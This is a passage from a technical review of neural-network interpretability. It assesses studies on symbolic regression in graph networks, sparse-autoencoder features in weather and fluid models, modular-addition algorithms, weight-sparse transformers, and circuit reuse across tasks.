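where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the bodies and $r$ is the total distance. This looks unfamiliar, but it is the usual law in rotated coordinates, since $\Delta x / r^3$ is the horizontal part of an inverse-square force. The wiring makes the search much easier. Instead of one formula for the motion of many bodies, the researchers need a formula for a single pair.

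Even then, the formula may not be unique. The message function in the equation above also takes the receiving body's mass as an input, so it could divide the force by that mass instead of leaving the division to the update function. The network would make the same predictions, but its messages would be accelerations. Physicists call the message a force because they prefer that form to the equivalent ones.

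Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known answer, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the properties of neighbouring clumps. The formula they extracted had a larger error than the network on the training data (0.081 against 0.063), but a smaller one on data unlike the training set (0.089 against 0.142). They took this as a sign that the formula generalises better, which makes it useful to a cosmologist. But it is a flawed explanation of the network, because two things that behave so differently on new data can't be computing the same function. One could test a formula as an explanation by replacing the network's message function with it and checking whether the predictions stay the same on unfamiliar inputs.

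### What Newton's law required

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulations to the real solar system. They trained a GNN on 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Each body had one adjustable number for its mass, which the network had to learn along with the force. Symbolic regression on the learned force then gave Newton's law of gravitation:

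$$\mathbf{F}_{ij} = -\,G\,\frac{m_i\, m_j}{r^2}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction from body $j$ to body $i$.

Lemos and colleagues supplied Newton's second and third laws of motion, but not the masses or the form of the law of gravity. The network's messages were therefore forces by construction, and the Earth's force on the Moon was always equal and opposite to the Moon's force on the Earth. They also required the law of gravity to be the same everywhere in space and in every direction. The GNN's structure added the assumptions that bodies act on each other in pairs, that these effects add up, and that one law covers every pair. This left mainly the force's dependence on distance and the two masses to be found.

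The masses weren't fully determined either. Cancelling $m_i$ gives an acceleration of size $G m_j / r^2$, so doubling every mass and halving $G$ would leave all the orbits unchanged. The data determine only the ratios of the masses, so someone has to choose the unit.

Each of these assumptions is explicit and supported by other evidence, so none is a weakness in itself, but they limit what the result shows about interpretability. The equation of motion uses this network's messages as forces, so they can't take on a meaning unrelated to their name, as can happen in P-NET. But an investigator who doesn't yet know the right equation of motion can't build it into the network.

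### A cyclone feature in a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is a graph neural network with 36.7 million weights. Its 40,962 nodes are points on the globe, and each node has 512 activations that are updated over 16 rounds of message passing. As in the Sokoban network, researchers know which place each set of activations belongs to, but not what the activations mean.

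MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for the meaning with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{k=1}^{4096} z_k\, \mathbf{d}_k, \qquad \text{at most 32 of the } z_k \text{ non-zero}$$

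The vector $\mathbf{h}$ holds a node's 512 numbers, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_k$ is a feature's direction, and $z_k$ is how strongly that feature is present. Because few features are active at once, each is more likely to represent one thing.

After the eighth round, one of the 4,096 features was active mostly where there were tropical cyclones. A simple classifier based on this feature alone had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single number among the original 512. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best original number scored 0.30, so an SAE isn't always necessary to find something readable.

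To find out whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its activation by $1 + \gamma$ at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Positive values of $\gamma$ gave a stronger storm and negative values a weaker one, on roughly the same path. Only the largest increase, 50%, produced a physically impossible storm. They then checked whether the winds around the eye matched the pressure, using

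$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the speed of the wind around it, and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes, the two sides stayed close to each other.

This is good evidence that the feature affects the strength of storms, but weaker evidence that it represents a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that later layers may repair an altered state, and these layers were trained on realistic weather, so they might produce balanced winds from many different changes. Multiplying an activation leaves it at zero wherever it was zero, so the experiment can't show whether the feature could create a storm. The researchers also don't report making the same change to an unrelated feature.

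MacMillan and Ouellette also found two features whose activity tracked sea ice extent in the Arctic and the Antarctic. GraphCast receives no sea ice data, so they suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. Polar temperatures, which GraphCast does receive, also follow the seasons, so a feature for cold polar air could look much the same as one for ice.

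A control SAE, trained on a GraphCast with random weights, also produced features with daily and yearly cycles, since the weather data contain those cycles. But these features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained GraphCast looked more like weather. Such controls matter because, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

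GraphCast's specialised wiring also complicated interpretation, because some features were active at particular points of its mesh whatever the weather. The designers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and the points from the early divisions have more and longer connections. As in P-NET, some apparent findings about the subject actually reflect the network's wiring.

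### The same storm in different dictionaries

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, tested how much the cyclone feature depends on the particular SAE. They trained five SAEs for each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In the eighth layer, the best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five SAEs. It beat the runner-up by 0.31 in one SAE, but the two were almost level in another. So there isn't a single cyclone feature that any SAE will find.

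The general pattern was more stable. Liu and colleagues measured how many features share the information about a property by turning each feature's score into a share $p_i$ of the total and computing

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Two features with equal shares give 2. In the SAE that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the result was 18.5 for a cyclone's position, 59.5 for the shape of its pressure field and 703 for its intensity. The intensity measure is rather lenient, because a feature can do well if its average activation is about right, even if it doesn't track the storm's strength. Information about position was always spread over several of the four features that best matched it, and at least one of these usually matched the pressure field too. This held in all five SAEs and at every depth, although Liu and colleagues chose to use four features after looking at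 one of the SAEs.

Liu and colleagues also found that, from the eighth layer onwards, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position, so "a cyclone is here" is not quite the right label for some of these features. This makes sense because the model's task is to predict the weather six hours ahead, but a researcher who compared the feature only with current storms would count its forecasts as errors. The study didn't test whether GraphCast uses these features.

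### A fluid model without a catalogue

Cyclones are an unusually easy target, because meteorologists record where each one is and how strong it is. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (*Sparse probes and murky physics*, 2026) had no such records when they applied an SAE to Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form whorls. The SAE produced 22,528 features from one layer of Walrus, so they needed a way to choose which to examine.

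They ranked the features by how closely each one's total activation followed *enstrophy*, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int_\Omega |\omega|^2\, dx$$

where $\omega$ is the local rate of rotation and $\Omega$ is the whole area. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85, far above the 0.30 that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set as the threshold for significance. But about 10% of all the features passed that threshold (a caption in their appendix gives 6%), so passing it says little about any one of them.

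The threshold may be too low. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald calculated it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time, which destroys any gradual trend. Two quantities that both change steadily during a simulation will be correlated even if they are unrelated, and a threshold based on shuffled data doesn't account for this. When they used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was 0.50, barely above that test's threshold of 0.48.

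Early in two simulations with different fluid properties, the activation maps showed the same features active in similar places, such as along one side of the boundary between two layers. Later the resemblance faded, and a feature could change its behaviour completely from one time step to the next. In a third simulation, even the best-ranked features showed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether the cause is Walrus, the SAE or their way of choosing features.

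GraphCast is a GNN and Walrus is a transformer, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to be a fair comparison of the architectures. Like GraphCast, Walrus keeps separate activations for each part of the area, on a 32×32 grid, so investigators know which location an activation belongs to in both models. The more obvious difference is that a cyclone has an agreed definition, while a whorl in a simulation has no label.

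### Judging an explanation by what we already know

*Critical assessment in the age of AI*, an article on computational biology, argues that checking a model's explanations against established science can help us decide how far to trust the model. This is reasonable when the explanation could have failed the check. For example, Lemos and colleagues' search could have returned an inverse-cube law, and P-NET could have ranked the wrong gene first in Miller and colleagues' simulations.

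Agreement with existing knowledge is much weaker evidence for an explanation when researchers chose the explanation because it agrees. Someone who looks through thousands of features or pathways will nearly always find a few familiar ones, and will probably report those. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (2023) warns that researchers often present the confirmation of known relationships as evidence that a model is biologically plausible, even though untrained networks can also produce explanations that look meaningful. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, covers 59 studies that trained networks on labelled data. Researchers checked whether their results were biologically plausible in 25 of these studies, but tested whether the explanations were stable, robust or faithful to the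 model in only one.

Judging features by whether they agree with the textbook also works against discoveries, because an investigator will discard a feature that represents something real but unknown, and keep one that matches a familiar name by accident. A fairer procedure is to decide in advance which phenomena to look for and report the failures too. MacMillan and Ouellette did this with a published set of labels for three kinds of extreme weather. They found features for cyclones and atmospheric rivers, but the best F1 score for atmospheric blocking, where a stationary weather system holds up the normal flow of air, was 0.1. That failure makes the cyclone result more credible, because it shows that the method doesn't find a feature for every phenomenon researchers look for.

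## Is it the architecture that helps, or size, narrow training and sparsity?

The networks that researchers have explained most fully had specialised wiring, but they were also small, narrowly trained and, in the case of the Bellman-Ford network, sparse. Any of these properties could have made them easier to explain. The evidence so far is strongest for sparsity, because researchers have varied it in ordinary transformers while keeping most other things the same. Architecture affects which procedure a network learns, but general architectures also learn readable procedures.

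### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others gave every token the same attention weight, which makes them equivalent to a multilayer perceptron.

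The two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely both placed the numbers on circles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Adding these angles gives 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. The network with ordinary attention added angles in this way, using what is called the *clock* procedure. This requires multiplying the two numbers' coordinates, which attention can do.

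The network with equal attention used a different procedure, the *pizza*. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so each answer has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of a pizza. A network can double an angle $t$ approximately with absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute:

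$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

At 15 degrees the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.87, which is close enough to be useful.

The pizza procedure has a weakness. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is nearly as far from the centre as the numbers themselves (0.97 of the radius), but the midpoint between 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the radius away. For two numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre itself, so the network can't tell whether the answer is 8 or 10. The scores that the two procedures give to a possible answer $c$ differ by exactly this distance:

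$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers.

The network reduces the problem by using several circles with different spacings. For example, modulo 59, numbers that differ by 10 are 183 degrees apart on a circle where consecutive numbers are 3 places apart, but 43 degrees apart on one where they are 17 places apart. The equal-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

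Zhong and colleagues confirmed which procedure this network used by isolating each circle and comparing the network's scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. They then trained many networks with different mixtures of ordinary and equal attention. Networks used the pizza procedure below a certain share of ordinary attention and the clock procedure above it, and this threshold was higher for wider networks. All of these networks had perfect accuracy, so the difference was visible only in their internals.

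Many other networks used neither procedure in its pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had nearly perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these cases for future work.

### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, the pizza and the solutions found by multilayer perceptrons are all versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us work out a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced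 numbers, called a *coset*, and only 10 is in both sets.

This can't work directly for 59 because it is prime, so no smaller number except 1 divides it. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset* as a run of neighbours on one of the network's circles. On the circle where adding 1 moves you 3 places, the neighbours of 10 are 30 and 49, so 49, 10 and 30 form an approximate coset. A neuron that responds to this set supports all three answers, and neurons that use other circles rule out the wrong ones.

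In their model, a first-layer neuron receives a sum of two waves with the same frequency $f$:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f (a - s_a)}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f (b - s_b)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the modulus and $s_a$ and $s_b$ shift the waves. The neuron's contribution to each answer $c$ is then proportional to $\cos(2\pi f(c - s_a - s_b)/n)$. McCracken and colleagues fitted such waves to perceptrons and to clock and pizza transformers with one to four layers. When they replaced the real neurons with the fitted waves, accuracy usually stayed the same.

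They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, as long as

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and six for $n = 590$. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with $n$, which is good evidence that the networks have something in common.

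"Approximate coset" is a loose term, though. It allows a run of neighbours of any length, and a wave is always positive over one unbroken stretch of its circle, so any wave-shaped neuron fits. The fitted waves and the number of frequencies are better evidence than the match with the theorem. Waves in $a$ and $b$ separately were enough for every layer of the perceptrons, but later layers of the transformers also needed waves in the sum $a + b$.

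Whether these networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description. The shared account is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will use. To predict which sums it will answer with the lowest confidence, we need to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because only the pizza does poorly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Similarly, two graph networks could both "find shortest paths by combining shorter ones" and still respond differently when an investigator changes one node's distance.

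Even small changes to a general architecture altered the solution. McCracken and colleagues found that a perceptron with one hidden layer learns every possible frequency (29 for $n = 59$) if each number has its own input. For reasons they don't know, it learns only a handful if it first learns a vector for each number.

### Making a transformer sparse

Modular addition shows that a network without specialised wiring can be readable, but it is a tiny task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made transformers for Python code easier to inspect without building in anything about Python. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest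 models.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, replacing each removed one's activation with its average. They then measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting the non-zero weights that connected its parts.

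At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit also made the model much worse at the task.

The factor of 16 depends partly on how Gao and colleagues counted connections. Their search removed neurons and channels but not individual connections. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 connections between them, and all 100 count even if only a few matter. A sparse model might have 12. Removing unnecessary connections as well could therefore narrow the gap, although someone tracing the dense circuit would still have to work out which connections matter.

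The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One early neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. As with the reachability shortcut in the shortest-path network, the explanation could be used to predict which inputs would make the network fail.

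Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero also made its predictions worse. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, partly because current chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers.

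The explanations also have limits. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and traced them by hand, which took a researcher roughly a day per circuit. The researchers report that the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the swap test that the explanation of backward chaining passed with scores close to 1.

Even so, this is the best available test of a single factor, because the sparse and dense models were both transformers trained on code. But sparsity doesn't guarantee readable units. P-NET, the cancer network wired according to known biological pathways, is also sparse, and the names of its units are unreliable. One difference is that P-NET's possible connections came from a database, whereas the sparse transformers' surviving weights were selected during training.

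### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains a network's behaviour on one task, but its parts may do other things on other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe briefly when each weight matters in any text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules to describe those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

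A good rule covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out the rest. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 2 units above its original value, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves the loss 9 units above that value, those places account for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

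They then tested each weight's best rule on ten new pieces of text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's share of describable weights was less than twice the dense model's on the original text, and about twice on a single new text (17.2% against 9.0%). It was about six times the dense model's when a rule had to do reliably well across all ten new texts.

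Part of the difference between sparse and dense models may come from measurement. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also compared weights with effects of similar size and report that the sparse models still did better, but the dense models had very few weights with large effects. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description.

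### Newer and larger image models

If small size alone made networks easier to interpret, larger ones should be harder. But larger networks could also be easier to interpret, because they have room to give each feature its own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the effect of size with more than 1,900 online participants and nine image models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, an older network with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

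The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model and used the guessing test described earlier. Before each choice between two new images, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. At least 63 people who passed the quality checks took part for each model, and 30 people judged each unit.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for all the models. Most differences between models weren't statistically significant, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Two of the models were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, but their units were no easier to understand on average, although their later layers were easier than their early ones.

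The 80% accuracy depended on an easy test, in which the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply. People could recognise what activated a unit most, but understood much less about how it usually behaved.

This study also compares specialised and general architectures, although that wasn't its main purpose. Convolutional networks have the grid structure of images built in, while the vision transformers it included assume less about that structure. Single units in the convolutional networks weren't clearly easier to interpret. Knowing which part of an image an activation belongs to evidently doesn't make the activation's meaning clear, just as knowing which node a vector belongs to in a graph network doesn't make the vector's meaning clear.

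But the test assumes that each feature belongs to a single neuron. A network could represent two features at right angles to each other, but rotated 45 degrees from its neurons' axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features at 0.71 of their strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes this from superposition, because the features don't overlap and a simple change of axes recovers them. A model could therefore fail the human test and still be easy to interpret with a different tool.

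Other studies suggest that small networks aren't always easier to read. Gao and colleagues increased the total size of their models while holding the number of non-zero weights constant, and both the predictions and the circuits improved. In the modular addition networks, first-layer neurons became closer to single waves as the networks became wider. But widening the small logic networks that Méloux and colleagues studied greatly increased the number of explanations that fitted them. The effect of size seems to depend mostly on how a network uses the extra capacity.

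### Training on one subject

A network that learns only one subject may have fewer features to store, so they may not need to overlap as much. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for overlap in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. PatchTST cuts each series into short pieces and treats each piece as a token. Yıldırım used a single-layer version, whose forecasts were broadly comparable to published results for a three-layer version, though noticeably worse on traffic.

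He trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's internal activations. These autoencoders rewrite activations as a few features from a learned dictionary. If many features shared directions, a larger dictionary should separate them and preserve the forecasts better. But a dictionary eight times as large changed the forecasting error by only 0.214% on average. Making the ten most active features five times as strong moved the forecasts by only 0.031 on average, on a scale where each series has a standard deviation of about 1.

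A third test was less clear. Without superposition, much of the largest dictionary should go unused. This happened only for the traffic data, where more than half of the features stayed inactive in three of the four settings. On the other seven datasets, at least 93% of features were active. Yıldırım replies that features can be active without affecting the forecasts. That is possible, but then this test doesn't support his conclusion.

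Even if Yıldırım is right about superposition, the network may still be hard to explain. He didn't identify what any feature means, and features that barely affect the output are of little use in an explanation. He suggests that the network may spread its computation over many redundant parts, which could make it harder to explain.

The cause is also uncertain. This transformer was trained on one dataset at a time, but it was also very small. Simple linear models do about as well on the same forecasts, so the task may need few features whatever network is used. Yıldırım mentions two studies that found interpretable features in Chronos models, which are much larger and trained on many kinds of time series. Those studies were designed to answer a different question, so they don't isolate the effect of narrow training either. A better test would be to train the same transformer once on a single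 subject and once on many, and apply the same methods to both.

Other results suggest that narrow training isn't enough to make a network easy to interpret. Gao and colleagues trained all their models on Python, yet the dense ones still had much larger circuits than the sparse ones. Graph networks that only had to recognise a few cycle lengths still stored several features in nearly the same direction. Narrow training does help the investigator by leaving fewer possible behaviours to explain. The Sokoban researchers could look for a planned route because their network only played Sokoban.

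### Better tools

The same network can also seem easier or harder to interpret depending on the method used to inspect it. For instance, a network might store two features in one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, where neither feature is ever negative. If the features rarely occur together, a positive $h$ gives the first and a negative $h$ gives the second, so a tool that checks the sign can read both almost perfectly. According to the superposition survey, any tool that can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant misses at least half of each feature's variation as the features become rare.

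Real tools can differ just as much. Gao and colleagues' search found much smaller circuits than one that ranks components by gradients did in the same model. The graph network study by He and colleagues used a gradient method, so comparing the two studies' circuit sizes would partly compare the search methods. For image models, one method generates artificial images that activate a chosen unit. Researchers had tuned it mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues had to adjust it for other models, and left it out for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted version.

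Transformers have probably gained the most from recent work on interpretability tools, which puts graph networks at a disadvantage in any comparison. Gao and colleagues point to a 2025 method that traces circuits in commercial language models, although it doesn't fully explain the models' attention patterns.

Automation could make comparisons fairer. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead used the same automatic analyst for every model, with the same number of attempts and the same pass mark. A similar procedure could compare a graph network with a transformer, as long as the analyst is equally good at describing nodes and tokens.

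| Factor | Best evidence | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Zhong and colleagues varied attention on one task, and the networks switched procedure | Both procedures are readable, and neither network was specialised |
| Sparse weights | Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller; Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe 9.6% of weights instead of 1.5% | Dense circuits include unneeded connections, and single dense weights have effects that are hard to measure |
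| Size and newer designs | Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement across nine image models | Size, design and training often changed together, and the test covers only single units |
| Narrow training | Yıldırım found little sign of superposition in a forecasting transformer | The network was tiny and the task simple, with no broadly trained network for comparison |
| Tools and effort | Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in the same model with a better search | No study compares graph networks and transformers using equally developed tools |

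## Do findings about one task carry over to another task?

Networks often reuse components for related tasks, but an explanation found on one task can fail on another, and sometimes even on a reworded version of the same task. Two circuits can share many connections and still do different things. Conversely, Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections worked equally well on rare and common tokens.

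### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. He and colleagues use a weighted version that counts each connection by the size of its weight:

$$J_w(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{e \in A \cap B} |W_e|}{\sum_{e \in A \cup B} |W_e|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two circuits and $W_e$ is the weight of connection $e$. Suppose $A$ has three connections, with weights 2.0, 0.3 and −0.2, and $B$ has two, with weights 2.0 and 0.5, and that the connection with weight 2.0 is the same in both. The circuits then share one of four distinct connections, so the plain similarity is 0.25. The weighted similarity is 2.0/3.0, or 0.67.

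Weighting keeps many tiny connections from hiding a large shared one. But a connection with a large weight may matter for every task, which raises the overlap between all pairs of circuits, even unrelated ones. In the extreme case, ranking connections by weight alone ignores the task, so every task gets the same circuit and every pair has an overlap of 1. He and colleagues left this ranking out of their comparison for that reason.

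Random circuits are too easy a baseline for measuring overlap, because two random sets of 500 connections from a network with 99,712 would share only two or three. A more informative baseline for the overlap between circuits for related tasks is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks in the same network.

### Seven algorithms in one network

The network with 99,712 connections is the GNN that He and colleagues trained on seven textbook algorithms at once. Two of them are breadth-first search and depth-first search. Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm both find shortest paths, but Dijkstra's processes the nodes in order of distance. Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. The last two find *articulation points* and *bridges*, the nodes and edges whose removal would split the graph.

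Each task has its own simple input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer processor that runs repeatedly. He and colleagues looked for circuits only in this processor. For each task, they scored its connections and built a circuit from the 500 top-scoring ones, plus the paths needed to connect them to the processor's inputs and outputs. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the processor.

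The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped strongly, and so did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. These overlaps are what you would expect from textbook descriptions, because the first three algorithms all use edge lengths, and the standard ways of finding articulation points and bridges rely on depth-first search.

### A shared algorithm or shared heuristics?

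The network's accuracy makes it doubtful that the shared connections carry out the textbook algorithms:

| Task | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Dijkstra | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Prim | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Articulation points | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | 78.7% | 88.2% |

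The network fails on most nodes of larger graphs, so it does not execute Prim's algorithm or depth-first search correctly. He and colleagues found their circuits on graphs of 16 nodes, where the network does better. The circuits therefore describe procedures that work fairly well on small graphs but not on large ones.

The overlap between Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford is the least surprising. Both tasks have the same kind of input and the same correct output, the previous node on the shortest path to each node. The network could use one procedure for both, which would be consistent with the nearly equal accuracies. If it does, we can't infer from the overlap which of the two algorithms it follows, or whether it follows either. In the extreme case of the reachability shortcut, two tasks had almost the same circuit because the network had never learned one of the algorithms.

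Prim's algorithm is a better test because it compares the lengths of single edges, while Dijkstra's compares the lengths of whole routes from the start. Suppose edge s–a has length 4, s–b has length 1 and b–a has length 3.5. Starting from s, Prim's algorithm attaches a to b, because 3.5 is less than 4. Dijkstra's algorithm attaches a to s, because the route through b has length 4.5. A network could have separate components for calculating these quantities and a shared one for picking the smallest. Or it could use a crude rule for both tasks, such as preferring short edges, which is often right. If the b–a edge had length 2, both algorithms would attach a to b. One could tell which the network does by testing it only on graphs where the algorithms disagree, and checking whether its wrong answers on one task are the right answers on the other.

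In the other group, the network is 97.4% accurate on articulation points but only 36.4% accurate on depth-first search, so it is unlikely to find the points by that search. The tasks may share something simpler, such as a signal for nodes with few neighbours. However, a rough calculation from the density of the 80-node graphs suggests that only about one node in twenty is an articulation point. Always answering "no" would then be right about 95% of the time, which makes the 97.4% less impressive.

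Some of the overlap may also come from the corrupted inputs. For Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, He and colleagues removed the mark on the starting node, the node positions (numbers that tell the nodes apart) and the edge lengths. Connections that read edge lengths could therefore score highly on all three tasks, whatever the network did with the lengths afterwards. This explanation fits the group around depth-first search less well, because the node positions are the only input they removed for all three of those tasks, and they removed them for the other four tasks too.

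### Reuse in language models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provided early evidence that a language model can use much of the same circuit for two tasks that look unrelated. In one task, GPT-2 Medium had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. In the other, it was given a list of three objects of different colours and asked for the colour of one of them.

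The model begins both tasks by detecting a repetition. In the name task, some attention heads detect that the name Tom occurs twice, *inhibition heads* reduce later heads' attention to it, and *mover heads* copy the remaining name. In the colour task, similar heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list. Other heads then direct the mover heads towards the right colour instead of away from the wrong ones.

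The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25 of them, so their plain Jaccard similarity was 0.78. However, Merullo and colleagues note that the name circuit in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with the model's circuit for deciding whether one number is greater than another.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the explanation of the name task could be used to correctly predict how the model behaves on the colour task. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This rise alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because steering a model away from wrong answers might raise its accuracy however the model works.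 The better evidence is that later heads changed in the specific ways expected from the name circuit.

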